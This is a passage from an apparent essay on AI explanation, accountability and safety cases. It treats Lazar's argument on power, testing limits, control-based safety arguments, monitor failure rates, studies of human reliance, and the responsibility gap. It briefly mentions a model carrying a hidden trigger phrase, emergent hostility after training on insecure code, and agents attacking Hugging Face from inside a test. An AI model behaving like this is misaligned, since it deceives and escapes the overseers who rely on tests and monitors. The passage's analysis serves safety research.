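5. So the powerful owe the community such explanations.

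The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Lazar supports with the example of a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town meant to give the constable authority, but you can't tell a real constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

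If Lazar is right, the system of decisions usually needs explaining more than each individual decision does. An applicant whom a lender rightly refused may have no complaint of her own, but everyone else can still object that the lender is accountable to no one. The powerful must be able to explain particular decisions when the community asks, but they needn't provide an explanation with every decision.

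When the unpredictability comes from sampling, nobody can foresee a single output, but a lender can measure and publish how often its model refuses each kind of applicant. Citizens could check some of this without the lender's help by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one respect. A new version of the model is more of a problem, since its tendencies may differ and the lender would have to measure them again.

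The argument applies only to high-stakes governing power, which a phone company may not be exercising when it turns down one customer. The case is much stronger for a credit agency whose scores determine who gets phones, loans and flats. An explanation of the whole system also wouldn't have been enough for CK, who complained that her own result didn't match what the company had told her. Lazar accepts that individuals may have a separate right to an explanation.

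### Assurance before release

Before releasing a system, a developer wants to know how it will behave on inputs it has never received. Suppose she runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous output. She can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that her tests resemble real use. At a million requests a day, the system could still produce about 300 dangerous outputs daily. If users start asking about things her tests didn't cover, the tests no longer support even that limit.

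Explaining a model's outputs on tests can hint at failures that the tests don't cover. For example, a camel classifier could correctly label ten thousand pictures of meadows and deserts and still fail on a beach. A single correct explanation showing that it relied on the grass would hint at this failure.

But an explanation that reveals one danger doesn't show that there are no others. A developer could correctly explain every output that one of Betley and colleagues' models gave when its trigger phrase was absent, and still learn nothing about what the phrase would do. To rule out a dangerous output, she would have to show that no input could make the network produce it, which requires something much closer to a complete explanation of the whole network.

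Developers of dangerous technology often have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs write them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four arguments that an AI developer could use:

- **Inability.** The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even if it tries.
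- **Control.** Safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** It could cause a catastrophe but won't.
- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Only the argument from trustworthiness depends heavily on why the system behaves as it does. The first argument requires good tests of capability, and the second requires good tests of the safeguards. The second can work for a system that nobody understands, but it becomes harder to make as systems get more capable. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

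Combining safeguards also takes some understanding of how they fail. If a system attempts something dangerous in at most 3 tasks in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1 attempt in 50, then a dangerous attempt gets past the monitor in at most 6 tasks in a million. This assumes that the two failures are independent. If the unusual inputs that trigger dangerous attempts also cause the monitor to miss them, the true figure could be close to 3 in 10,000, fifty times higher. An explanation of why each fails would help the developer decide which figure to believe.

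### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Some safeguards rely on a person to notice when a system is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help with this, in a preregistered, controlled experiment with 308 people. Participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it cited sources.

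The explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. So the explanations helped people notice errors mainly when they were visibly bad. They were arguments for an answer rather than accounts of what the network had done, so the experiment doesn't show that a faithful explanation would have the same effect.

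An earlier set of experiments comes closer to testing that. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants to estimate New York apartment prices with advice from a simple statistical model. Only some participants could see the model's formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation of the model. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but people who saw either formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

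A high simulatability score is therefore not enough to show that an explanation will help a human overseer. She may correctly predict what the system will output and still miss that the output is wrong. A developer whose safety case relies on the overseer should test how many planted errors she catches with and without the explanations.

### The responsibility gap

When a system does harm in spite of all this, people want to know who is to blame. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines the answer may be nobody:

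1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires them to be able to foresee how it will behave.
2. The maker or the user of an ordinary machine has that control. If it does harm, then either the maker built it badly or the user misused it.
3. A learning machine gets its rules from experience, so neither of them can predict what it will do, even in principle.
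4. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. It may therefore harm someone whom nobody can fairly be asked to answer to.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

Critics usually attack the argument's first premise, which leaves open how much a person has to foresee. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen had left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, where it exploded and burned him badly. Although nobody could have expected an explosion, the judges held that the foreseeable risk of a child getting burned by playing with the lamps was enough for liability.

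A company that sells a chatbot for medical questions can't foresee which sentence will hurt which patient, but it can foresee that some of the advice will be dangerous, and it chose to sell the chatbot anyway. Even if a harmful sentence depended on an unlucky random draw that nobody controlled, someone had decided that one dangerous answer in 10,000 was acceptable.

The third premise is also weaker for today's chatbots than for systems that keep learning during use, because the company can test the same network it sells. If it doesn't test the network, it can hardly claim that it couldn't have known.

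How far this reply goes depends on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Almost any harm from a chatbot's writing is foreseeable if it is described only as "harmful text", but "hostility to humans after training on insecure code" surprised even the experts whom Betley and colleagues asked. The narrower description seems fairer to the first developer who ran into the problem, but it does not excuse anyone who trains a model on similar data now, because the results are public. Research on surprising behaviour can therefore make developers responsible for more kinds of harm.

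The law can also hold someone liable without blaming her, as it does with the keeper of a dangerous animal that escapes through no fault of hers. This compensates the victim, but it doesn't close the gap that Matthias described for a truly new kind of harm, where nobody seems to deserve blame.

Explaining a harmful output mostly helps to divide responsibility among the people who could have prevented it. Lazar points out that any effect of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, might come from its training data, its pre-training, its fine-tuning or the software around it. A lender is at fault if its log shows that the model received the wrong application, but the developer bears more of the responsibility if a reward encouraged the behaviour.

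Whether somebody was careless can be judged from records of the tests they ran and the warnings they read. The European Parliament and Council have given the EU's AI Office the power to order the companies it supervises to explain their systems and to keep the data and documents it needs. A memo showing that a company knew about a fault before release will often be more useful for settling blame than the random seed used to generate one bad reply.
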